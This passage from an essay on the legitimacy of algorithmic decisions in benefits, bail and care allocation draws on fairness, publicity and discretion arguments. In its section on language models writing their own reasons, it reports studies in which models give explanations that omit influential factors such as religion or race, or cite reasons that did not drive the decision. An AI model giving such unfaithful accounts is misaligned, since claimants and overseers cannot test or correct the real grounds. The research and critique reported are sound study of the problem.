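The next flaw is unequal error rates, which better engineering cannot fully remove. Suppose 4 per cent of claims from shift workers are improper, but only 1 per cent of claims from salaried workers. In both groups, the model catches 80 per cent of the improper claims, and half of the claims it flags are improper. Among 10,000 shift workers, it correctly flags 320 people and wrongly flags another 320, or 3.3 per cent of those with proper claims. Among 10,000 salaried workers, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 80, or 0.8 per cent.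 A flag is equally reliable for both groups, yet a shift worker with a proper claim is about four times as likely to receive one. If the agency equalised that risk, either the reliability of flags or the share of improper claims caught would have to differ between the groups. Wang and colleagues therefore regard statistical tests of fairness as ways to detect injustice, and look for remedies outside the software, such as helping defendants get to court.

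The last two flaws concern how people respond to a system. People need a way to challenge its mistakes, but explanations and appeals reduce the savings from automation. If all 1,960 wrongly flagged people appealed, and each appeal took three hours, the agency would need 5,880 hours of staff time. People also adapt to what a system measures. American officials rejected a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add, partly because it would have improved younger patients' chances of a transplant and so given them less reason to look after their kidneys. If benefit claimants learned that reporting a move raised their score, dishonest claimants would stop reporting moves, and the model would increasingly flag honest ones.

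Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that its use is impermissible unless the developer or the organisation using it can answer all seven objections. They judge these systems by the promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers use to sell them, without adopting any theory of who is entitled to hold power. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say that the approach fails "on its own terms".

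Placing the burden of proof on the agency seems right for decisions as serious as stopping someone's income, since the agency can inspect the system and claimants cannot. The evidence that every system has every flaw is weaker. Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws, and in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for one life insurance tool, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a similar system or from their own analysis. They attribute many of the gaps to developers' secrecy, which is a good reason to demand disclosure but not evidence of the flaws.

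### Which comparison is fair

Officials share most of these flaws. A judge setting bail is also predicting behaviour that is hard to foresee, and may treat an arrest as if it were a crime. Caseworkers trained in one city may misjudge claimants in another, and claimants learn what to tell them. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. In the invented example, officials wrongly flag 980 more people than the model does, and those people would take little comfort in knowing that a person had made the mistake.

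This reply works against anyone who would reject the model simply for having flaws, but it does not show that the agency should adopt it, because the agency has more than two options. Wang and colleagues report that, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can calculate by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. The credit-scoring company FICO kept simpler models because complex ones did only slightly better and were harder to interpret. When a resource is scarce, as with research grants, an institution could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues also allow that a flawed system may be acceptable if every alternative, including having no system, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

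It is therefore fairer to compare complete procedures that the agency could afford. If the model costs £2 million a year, one of the alternatives is the present procedure with £2 million worth of extra caseworkers. Comparing the model only with an overworked office as it runs today would be too lenient, and comparing it with an ideal caseworker would be too strict.

Some disparities will appear whichever procedure the agency chooses. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when public bodies rank people for scarce help. Suppose two groups of 100 families need housing, and 40 families in one group and 10 in the other are in urgent need. The authority houses urgent cases first and shares any remaining homes by lot. With 125 homes, it can expect to house 70 families from the first group and 55 from the second, so the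 ratio between the groups' chances is about 1.3. With 50 homes, it houses 40 and 10, and the ratio rises to 4, even though the authority has judged every family's need correctly. Moon and Guha show that with other numbers the ratio can grow without limit.

This disparity may be fair, since urgent need is a good reason for priority. But it comes from the ranking and the shortage of homes, so neither a more accurate model nor a return to caseworkers would remove it.

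### How models compare with judges

Much of the evidence on people and models comes from courts. Older studies mostly tested simple risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. The researchers randomly assigned 948 hearings to include the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, and 943 to go without it.

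Randomisation helped with the selective labels problem, in which a judge's own decisions determine which mistakes become visible. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. Because chance decided who got the score, the researchers could still compare the error rates of decisions made with and without the score.

The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. On its own, it tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended if released. A language model used in place of the judge also did worse, but language models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing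 decisions.

Recent language models have done much better when the task is to apply the law. In an experiment by Posner and Saran, *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case. It agreed with human judges most of the time but followed precedent more strictly than they did. A later experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 American federal judges on a more ordinary case. A passenger in a car accident has suffered $750,000 worth of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law caps damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

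In half of the case's eight versions, a firm rule required the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both parties lived. The versions also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 received the same documents 25 times for each version and was correct in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without step-by-step reasoning, and they did only slightly worse.

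Some of the judges' departures from the law may not have been mistakes. A loose standard gives a judge discretion, and the judges seem to have disliked the cap. The law required it in 46 per cent of their cases, but 31 per cent applied it. They may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of what she had lost. Posner and Saran acknowledge that if such departures help the law to develop and keep public acceptance, a model that never departs from the law could endanger the law.

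That worry is smaller for a benefits agency, because caseworkers have less licence than judges to depart from a rule they think unjust. The bigger limitation is that the 200 runs covered eight versions of one case, in which an earlier judge had established the facts and lawyers for both sides had set out the arguments. The result is good evidence that a current model can work out which rule applies to agreed facts, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a claimant hid her earnings, which is usually what the agency needs to know.

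The agency could run its own trial, but it would face a version of the selective labels problem. It learns whether a claim is improper only by investigating it, so if it investigates only flagged claims, it will never discover how many improper ones it missed. It would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. In the invented example, a sample of 1,000 claims left unflagged by the model would include about four improper ones, and a sample of 1,000 left unflagged by officials would include about eight. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the agency would need to investigate many thousands of unflagged claims before it could be confident that the model misses fewer improper claims than its staff do.

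## Reasons that those affected can obtain and test

Suppose the benefits agency's trial shows that its model makes fewer mistakes than its staff. A claimant whose payment has stopped writes to ask why. The agency replies that her claim scored 0.93 and that payments stop at 0.9. The reply is true, but she still does not know which condition of the statute she is supposed to have failed, so she cannot tell whether the agency has made a mistake or what evidence would correct it.

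Publicity is the requirement that a public decision rest on reasons that those affected can obtain and assess. Philosophers who defend it usually call it a condition of legitimacy. It concerns how an agency decides, so it bears mainly on whether automation is permissible, though some of these philosophers think it also affects who is entitled to decide.

### What publicity requires

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from Christiano's view that agencies have authority mainly as instruments of an elected assembly. Citizens then need some way to check that an agency is serving the assembly's aims. Beckman and his co-authors set three conditions:

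1. The decision must serve the ends of the democratic lawmaker.
2. It must rest on reasons that connect the law and the relevant facts to the particular case.
3. The people subject to the decision, and others with a stake in it, must have access to those reasons.

They distinguish publicity from transparency in government. Transparency gives citizens the information they need to help make law, while publicity serves them as people bound by it. An agency could publish its contracts and source code without giving a claimant the reason for its decision.

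An accurate model may do well on the first condition, but Beckman and his co-authors think it fails the second because it classifies people by their statistical similarity to others. The police may fine a motorist if they can show that she broke the speed limit, but not for driving a sports car, even if sports car drivers speed more often. A reoffending score resembles a fine for driving a sports car, since it measures how much a defendant has in common with people who were caught reoffending. Officials also profile people without computers, but they tend to rely on a few conspicuous features such as race or sex, whereas a model can use anything in the data.

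One could object that all evidence is general to some extent, since a court trusts a speed camera because such cameras have proved reliable with other cars. But the camera's reading depends on how fast this motorist drove. If she had driven more slowly, the reading would have been lower, but she would still have been driving a sports car. By this test, some parts of the agency's score are better evidence than others. A mismatch between a claimant's declared earnings and her tax records depends on what she earned and declared, but the number of times she has moved house would be the same even if every payment had been proper. The argument therefore counts against only some statistical evidence.

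The third condition, access, fails for several reasons at once. Beckman and his co-authors distinguish five kinds of opacity.

| Kind of opacity | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Observational | A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers spread across the network, so people can test its results but cannot read its rule. |
| Theoretical | Researchers cannot fully explain why some designs work better than others. |
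| Sociological | Politicians, journalists and officials often misunderstand what the systems can do. |
| Psychological | The systems fail in ways people do not expect, for example when somebody changes a few pixels in an image. |
| Legal | Suppliers keep their models secret as private property. |

These layers make each other worse. Beckman and his co-authors compare them to a trial in which the charge, the law and the evidence are all secret and the judge speaks in jargon. Any one of these would be unacceptable, and together they leave the defendant almost nothing to contest.

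Some layers of opacity matter more to a claimant than others. She does not need to know why one network design outperforms another, and the agency could remove the legal layer by refusing to buy secret software. Observational opacity is the most serious for her because it can prevent even an agency willing to explain her score from finding out why it was high.

Beckman and his co-authors qualify their argument by noting that it matters what a system replaces in practice and how staff use it. A police officer who matches a driver's face to her licence does not explain how he recognised her, so drivers lose no explanation when a roadside camera does the same thing. Overworked officials may approve whatever a system recommends, but staff at the Swedish Public Employment Service seem to have overridden a profiling tool more often than its designers intended.

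As a second qualification, Beckman and his co-authors eventually accept that an opaque system can be legitimate if the institution around it is public and gives reasons. The agency must openly justify adopting the system, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such systems themselves.

The agency could publish an excellent case for buying the score and still tell each claimant only her score, leaving the appeal tribunal to supply the reasons. That might work if the tribunal considered every claim afresh and payments continued in the meantime. But a claimant given no reasons may not realise she has grounds to appeal. When a decision takes away money that people live on, the agency itself should give the reasons.

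### Whether opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) gave the argument from opacity its best-known form. "Algocracy" is his word for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. His concern is that humans may be unable to understand how such systems work. He sets aside the worry that they collect personal data in secret, which is a matter of privacy.

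1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to take part in such procedures and comprehend them.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise draws on Estlund's view that superior knowledge does not entitle experts to rule, because people must be able to understand the justification for the procedures that govern them. Danaher illustrates the second with Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers understand the purpose of the arrangement but cannot find anything without the software. He fears that as agencies adopt one useful system after another, public decisions could become just as dependent on software.

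Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders. They need not follow every calculation, but an authority that respects them as equals must let them examine the factors it relies on. He claims only that opacity threatens legitimacy, because he weighs it against benefits such as better tax collection and possibly less bias. He doubts that it would be right to resist these systems altogether.

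The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that the first premise is too strong. He accepts only that a lack of comprehension gives us some reason, which other considerations can outweigh, to think a decision less legitimate. Even this weaker premise has some force. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before changing the law and holds the meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter, so hardly anyone can attend even though everyone is allowed to. An algorithm that people could understand only after long technical study is open to them in much the same way. The people these systems judge are often those with the least money for such study, and most other voters have little incentive to learn.

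Chomanski nevertheless defends some opaque systems. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A court sage advises her but never explains the advice. Independent auditors find that Oona judges more accurately with the sage's help, and that the sage alone would do better still. Chomanski thinks we should welcome the sage as an adviser, just as we would welcome it if Oona became more accurate through a skill she could not put into words. So he sees no good reason to object if she simply defers to the sage.

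He succeeds in weakening the premise, though Danaher could accept this, since he already weighs opacity against other things. The story of the sage is less persuasive, because it depends on trustworthy auditors who have measured everyone's accuracy. Lazar answers a similar argument from medicine, where patients sensibly take an effective drug even when nobody can explain how it works. Patients can rely on clinical trials and on trusted doctors who share their interest in getting well. People subject to a government's software often have none of these assurances. Even if a perfect audit showed that 95 of the sage's 100 convictions were correct, the five innocent prisoners would still have no reasoning to challenge on appeal.

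Mikhail Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* also challenges the first premise. It claims that opacity matters only through the violations of duties and rights that it causes. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have those duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new grounds for that view.

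The first step does not refute the premise where people have a right to challenge a decision, because they cannot use that right without understanding the decision. The second step does not help the benefits agency. Even if software owes nobody anything, the agency that uses it still owes the claimant a fair decision. Judge McMahon similarly held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications in the humanities grants case. Volkov's conclusion would matter more if an algorithm governed without an agency responsible for it.

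### Explaining to the public and to the claimant

Besides the person affected, the agency may owe an explanation to everyone in whose name it acts. In a 2021 handout, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that the powerful must explain their decisions to those "on whose behalf or by whose licence they act". In a later paper on democratic duties of explanation, he develops the argument by imagining a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens could never find out who was deciding or how. He thinks such a state could hardly count as legitimate or properly authorised.

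In a smaller example, a town agrees to appoint 100 litter constables, and a computer picks them at random without keeping any record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter but cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey, even if the computer did choose the stranger. He concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those in power have proper authority and are using it legitimately. His version of publicity therefore applies to both an institution's entitlement to power and its procedures.

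Since the duty is mainly to the political community, the agency need not write an explanation for every decision, provided it can supply one on request. Nor must it explain the mathematics of its model. But it must be able to show:

- which rules it applied, and what data the model learned from
- whether it treated like cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision
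- who made each choice, and who authorised them to make it.

Lazar would let the agency explain itself to elected representatives in private if publishing the details would help people to cheat. That may be reasonable for oversight, but a private briefing gives the claimant nothing to use in her appeal. Her interest in correcting a mistake supports a separate duty to explain the decision to her.

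Computer scientists often propose to meet that duty with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed her result. An immigrant might learn that he needed more money in the bank. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk accepts that such advice helps people get what they want, but warns that it also gives the state more power over their lives. If a child protection system advised parents to move house or undergo treatment, they would have little choice but to obey, and they could not question how the advice was linked to keeping their child.

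The advice can also be correct without justifying the policy. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. About 1,400 visa revocations followed within six weeks, and the students did not see the evidence against them. A counterfactual explanation might list the phrases a student should have deleted. Pamuk points out that others would then censor themselves, while the public would be no closer to knowing whether the policy was defensible. At the benefits agency, a claimant might learn that her payment would have continued if she had moved house once instead of twice. That explanation would at least expose the problem, since moving house is not a valid reason to stop a payment.

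Few people can interpret a tool's technical details, even when they are published. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Researchers then reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tool was racially biased. According to Pamuk, officials never publicly defended the tool's aims and compromises to the families it most affected.

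Pamuk instead asks officials to justify the whole system to the public. They should explain why they set it up, what it optimises, how they weighed one kind of error against another, and which groups gain or lose. Her main example of this succeeding is the case of the algorithm the British government used to predict A-level grades, which decide university places, after the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020. The algorithm used each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Telling each student how to get a better grade would not have addressed this unfairness. When officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep to past averages, the public could see where the unfairness came from. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's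 top civil servant lost their posts.

The case is also an objection to Lazar's approach, which Pamuk calls "forensic" because it checks a system against existing procedural standards. The A-level algorithm was properly authorised, applied rules consistently and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People rejected it on political grounds, because they saw it as one more advantage for private schools. The criticism is only partly fair, since Lazar also wants the value judgements implicit in a system's design made public so that citizens can object to them. He also requires appropriate evidence, and it is doubtful whether other pupils' past results are appropriate evidence of what one student deserves.

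An agency must give reasons in each individual case, even when it has justified the system as a whole. If the agency persuaded the whole country, including the claimant, that 0.9 is the right threshold, she would still need to know what she is supposed to have done wrong.

### Whether human officials are just as opaque

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics of opaque software expect too much of it because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill reconstructs their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* as follows.

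1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

There is good evidence that human decision-making is opaque. Chomanski cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, which found that judges' accounts of what influenced their sentences rarely matched what they did. In one bail study, judges said they weighed a complex set of considerations, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports on researchers who concluded that we "delude ourselves to understand" human decision-makers. They think demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people may harm society. The magazine adds that there must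 be clear evidence of this greater accuracy in each field.

Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that human minds evolved slowly and are opaque in much the same way as one another, whereas AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that destroys humanity by carrying out its instructions in some strange way, but the argument also applies to ordinary discrimination. Tribunals and campaigners know roughly how a prejudiced caseworker behaves, but a model could discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, though only for two kinds of situation.

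An opaque model may be easier to investigate than an opaque person, an advantage that Hill does not consider. An investigator can run the same file through a model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, while a caseworker would soon notice the repetition. But this helps only if somebody does the testing, so it gives the agency a reason to test its model but does not justify secrecy about it.

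Like Barocas and colleagues, Lazar compares software with an institution rather than a single mind. An institution can account for its procedure and evidence without analysing anyone's private motives. The double-standard objection therefore works against people who demand to understand completely how a model works, but not against a claimant who wants the reasons a caseworker would have had to give.

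The research on bail still poses a problem for this reply, because the judges gave reasons that did not reveal the main influence on their decisions. A duty to state reasons achieves little unless someone also checks those reasons against the pattern of decisions.

### Language models that write their own reasons

The benefits agency's scoring system produces only a number. A large language model could also write the claimant a letter explaining that her employer reported £900 for March and she declared £600. The letter would appear to give her a reason she can understand and test.

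In the humanities grants case, some of the rationales that ChatGPT generated made no sense even to the agency's acting chair. Better models produce fewer such obvious failures, but they can still give a sensible reason that had no influence on the result, which is a harder problem. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the factors behind an answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) classes an unfaithful explanation as incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and as unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

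Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for incomplete explanations in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They produced two versions of thousands of applications, differing in a single feature. Seven models then decided on both versions and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers counted a feature as an unstated bias if it significantly changed the decisions but the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. By "bias" they mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

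One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Several models also favoured women or applicants with names common among Black Americans when choosing whom to interview, usually by three to five percentage points, without citing sex or race. However, the models did cite the feature in most of the other combinations of model and feature that the researchers list.

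Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested for something closer to unsoundness. Small open models answered factual questions by choosing among several candidates with short profiles. They then had to name a candidate they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. One model rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence supplying the death, but kept its original answer when he added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football.

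Overall, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did with one set of three models, but there was no clear difference with a second set. In a pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped other models predict its behaviour. This held for every model tested, and the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at identifying which changes to a text would reverse their own answers. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear improvement with size among commercial models.

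An agency cannot assume that these figures hold for its own system. Rastogi's models were tiny by current standards, and stronger models have since followed those that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model for an explanation may change the decision, and that equally accurate models can give quite different explanations. The results still show that an agency cannot infer from a well-written letter that the stated reason produced the decision.

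### True causes and supporting reasons

Perhaps the agency does not need to know why the model flagged the claimant. If she earned £900 and declared £600, she failed a condition of the statute regardless. A tribunal would check the letter against her payslips, not against the model's workings. When caseworkers open a file on a hunch and find undeclared earnings, nobody thinks the hunch invalidates the finding.

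Lazar rejects this view. He uses "mere justification" for a statement that shows only that a decision was permissible. He argues that the public must also learn how and why the decision came about, because good results do not remove the objections to power. For the claimant with £300 of undeclared earnings, this requirement seems too strict, because the stated ground settles her case and she can test it with her own payslips.

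The argument is much more convincing where the law leaves room for discretion. When somebody has to judge whether a claimant had "good reason" for a late report, the file often contains evidence for either answer, just as the same debts supported both approving and rejecting a loan. Either loan letter would look defensible by itself. An applicant who suspected that religion had made the difference could never show it if the lender only had to give a respectable reason afterwards.

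Hidden causes can also matter when every letter is correct. If the model flagged undeclared earnings mainly among immigrants, everyone it flagged would have broken the rule, but other claimants who had also broken it would keep their money. Reading the letters one by one would not reveal this unfairness, because it lies in who received them.

Public justification therefore requires some of the truth about what caused a decision, but far less than a full account of the network. The decision should depend on the stated reason, so it should change when that reason disappears and stay the same when only an irrelevant fact changes. The claimant can test the first condition herself. If the agency says it stopped her payment because a payslip was missing, then gives a different reason for the same decision after she sends the payslip, she has grounds to suspect that the first reason was a pretext.

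She cannot test the second part, because she sees only her own file. The agency or an independent auditor would have to run paired files through the system, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and publish the results. Such tests detect only the influences that somebody thinks to check for. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model suggest features to test, and found that one model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, a feature that earlier manual studies had not examined. An auditor could still miss a feature that neither people nor software had suggested, so an audit that found no problems would not justify refusing to hear a claimant with evidence of such a feature.

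## Individual consideration and discretion in a bureaucracy

A claimant who reports a change late and sends the agency a letter from her hospital wants somebody to consider the letter before deciding whether she had good reason for the delay. An explanation of the decision would not be enough, because the agency could publish its audits and give her true reasons while applying a rule that ignored hospital letters. Whether it owes her more than audits and reasons is mainly a question about the permissibility of automation. But replacing officials' judgement can also affect institutional legitimacy, because it changes how an agency answers to the law and the public.

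### What a decision-maker owes the person concerned

Many scholars object to opaque systems in decisions about loans or parole, but they disagree about why transparent ones are morally better. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) propose that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, which require them to take proper account of the evidence and moral claims that bear on each person's case. Using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and Grant et al. think this weighs heavily against using opaque ones.

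The epistemic part of the duty concerns evidence. Here *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. A caseworker who relies on her memory of a tax record may get the facts wrong. If she leaves the hospital letter unopened, she ignores evidence she already has. If she counts the claimant's religion against her, she uses a fact that should play no part, even if it correlates with late reports.

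An accuracy test can easily miss a model's failure to consider evidence that matters in only a few cases. Suppose 200 of an agency's 100,000 claims depend on a letter from a hospital. A model that cannot read letters would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring them, even if it decided all 200 claims wrongly.

The practical part concerns what the decision-maker does with the evidence. Two caseworkers may agree that a claimant received £60 too much and that she has two children and no savings. One stops her payments until she repays it, and the other deducts £5 a week. Only the second has given much weight to what losing the income would do to her. In an automated system, this weighing has to be built into the decision rule. A threshold of 0.9 for everyone treats a wrongful stoppage as equally bad for a claimant with savings and one without. Grant and his co-authors also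 defend what they call duties of agential consideration, which go beyond the choice of a decision rule, and connect them with the case for explainable systems.

On this account, opacity is wrong because it prevents the agency from checking how the model treated the facts of a claim. If the agency cannot find out why a claim scored 0.93, it cannot tell whether the model left out a relevant fact, used an inadmissible one or gave a trivial one great weight. The model may have done none of these things, but the agency would be relying on luck. In an earlier talk under the same title, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) warned against starting from transparency, because the kind and amount of transparency people are due depend on what proper consideration requires in each setting.

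Starting from the agency's duties helps with two of the challenges that Grant and his co-authors address, the definition problem and the double standard problem. The agency does not need a single definition of transparency, which critics complain nobody can give exactly. It has to know enough to consider the claimant properly, which means a lot for a fraud score and very little for software that sorts the post. The charge of a double standard is also weaker, because a caseworker who acts on a hunch and never opens the claimant's letter breaches the same duty as an agency whose model cannot read it.

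Other critics put accuracy first. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes Alex John London's argument that doctors should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the extra mistakes harm patients. This argument has some force against Grant and his co-authors, since accuracy is one of their own evidential concerns. A model that ignores hospital letters but makes far fewer mistakes elsewhere might, on balance, treat claimants' evidence better than caseworkers do. Their conclusion allows for this, because a strong reason against a system can be outweighed by a stronger reason for it. The agency would have to show that it could not get the extra accuracy while also having somebody read the letters.

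*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that instead of explaining how an automated system works, people should justify its decisions afterwards with good moral reasons, and that they should generally not automate this task. A caseworker who has to write such a justification will at least look at the case, but only after the system has stopped the claimant's payment, and her job is to find reasons for that decision. If she may also reverse it, the claimant gets her consideration late, and otherwise gets only an argument for the decision.

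### The amputee and the form

The Arkansas home care algorithm relied on a form that an assessor filled in during a visit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts that the assessor recorded no foot problems on the form for one person because they were an amputee.

The entry was true, and publishing the program would have done little to expose the mistake. Readers would have learned that foot problems could affect how much care a person received, which sounds sensible. The form was at fault because it had no suitable place for the most important fact. The duties of consideration explain this wrong better than a demand for transparency does. The state's assessor had seen the missing foot, but the state's procedure discarded that evidence before the calculation began. A calculation that omits a missing foot cannot give weight to the help someone needs in getting upstairs, so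 the state failed in its practical duty as well as its epistemic one.

A new field for amputations would fix this case but not the next unforeseen one. The same limit can cost people money in commercial decisions. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who could get a better offer as a student. She can tell a human adviser that she is a student, but an automated system that doesn't collect this information can't use it.

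Fixed fields are less of an obstacle now that language models can read an assessor's notes. A current model would very probably identify "no foot problems" as the wrong answer for an amputee. This largely answers the objection that software cannot take in unexpected facts. The agency still has to know how much weight the model gives such a fact, and whether it gives similar facts the same weight in other files.

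### The clerk with a printed table

If the state had no software, a clerk might work out each person's hours from a printed table that her manager had forbidden her to depart from. She would read "foot problems: none", find the row and write down the number. The amputee would get the same hours as under the software, with just as little individual consideration.

If the algorithm wronged him, this procedure does too, so the duty of consideration gives no general reason to prefer people to software. The duty falls on the department, which breaches it by designing a process in which nobody may act on what the assessor saw. The clerk has one advantage over software, which is that she might notice the absurdity and telephone the assessor. But she can help only if the department allows it, and a department could also program its software to send odd cases to an official.

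Rules that ignore individuals can still be defensible. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes an American rule of 1960 that barred airlines from using pilots aged 60 or over, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many older pilots were at much lower risk than many younger ones. A healthy pilot of 60 got no individual consideration, but the regulator had considered pilots as a group and announced the rule, so the pilot could plan for it. The amputee could not have planned for the form, and his dependence on the care makes it harder to excuse a rule that did not fit him.

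Putting a person at the end of an automated process also does not ensure that anyone considers the case. Nevada planned to have generative AI draft rulings on benefit appeals for human referees to check. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a referee who disagreed with a draft would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore often be easier, and the article warns that referees might approve plausible drafts to raise their measured productivity. It adds that officials rubber-stamped decisions long before automation.

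Experiments suggest that people are poor at deciding when to trust such a system. Buijsman describes one in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their minds. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Their final answers were 53.9 per cent accurate, compared with 55.5 per cent for people working without help. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of AI. Those given a system that was 85 per cent accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate. Neither study concerned benefit claims, but an agency that relies on its staff to catch a good system's rare mistakes should expect them, like the recruiters, to spend less time and judge less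 well when the system is more accurate.

Buijsman recommends against using AI in ways that leave people merely checking its outputs. AI should instead support people so that they can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, the benefits agency could have a model find the missing payslips and the relevant part of the statute, then leave the caseworker to make the decision based on those documents.

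### Software as an indifferent official

Studying single cases doesn't show what happens to an agency when software takes over thousands of them. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that government AI often has more in common with a front-line official, or "street-level bureaucrat", than with a neutral source of information or a policymaker with values of its own, the two models many writers use. Like a caseworker, a system that decides claims applies a general policy to a particular person and has to settle matters that the policy leaves open.

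Comparing an AI system to a bureaucrat lets us ask about the system's moral dispositions, which need not involve feelings. A caseworker's disposition shows in what she notices, what she lets pass and whom she gives the benefit of the doubt, and a system's decisions can show a similar pattern. Vredenburgh argues that AI systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and that this can make the dispositions within an agency too similar.

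The idea of the indifferent bureaucrat comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's 2017 book on front-line officials. Zacka contrasts indifferent officials, who process cases at a distance, with those who mainly want to care for clients and those who mainly want to enforce the rules. Any of these attitudes becomes a fault when it crowds out the rest. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, report Zacka's argument that an agency benefits from the mixture because its officials' dispositions extend, correct and complement one another.

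A benefits caseworker who is quick to suspect fraud may notice that five claims share one bank account. A more sympathetic colleague may realise that a claimant who did not answer three letters cannot read. A more detached colleague keeps the queue moving and does not favour claimants who cry. If they discuss hard cases or take over one another's files, each can catch what the others miss. If every claim is decided by one system that cannot detect illiteracy, it will miss every claimant who cannot read.

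Zacka's reason for valuing discretion differs from an older one, which Schmitz and Bryson trace to Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon, who argued that officials need discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case. A capable enough system might fill those gaps, so the older reason weakens as AI improves. Better information processing would not replace the mixture of outlooks that Zacka values, and Schmitz and Bryson argue that it threatens that mixture.

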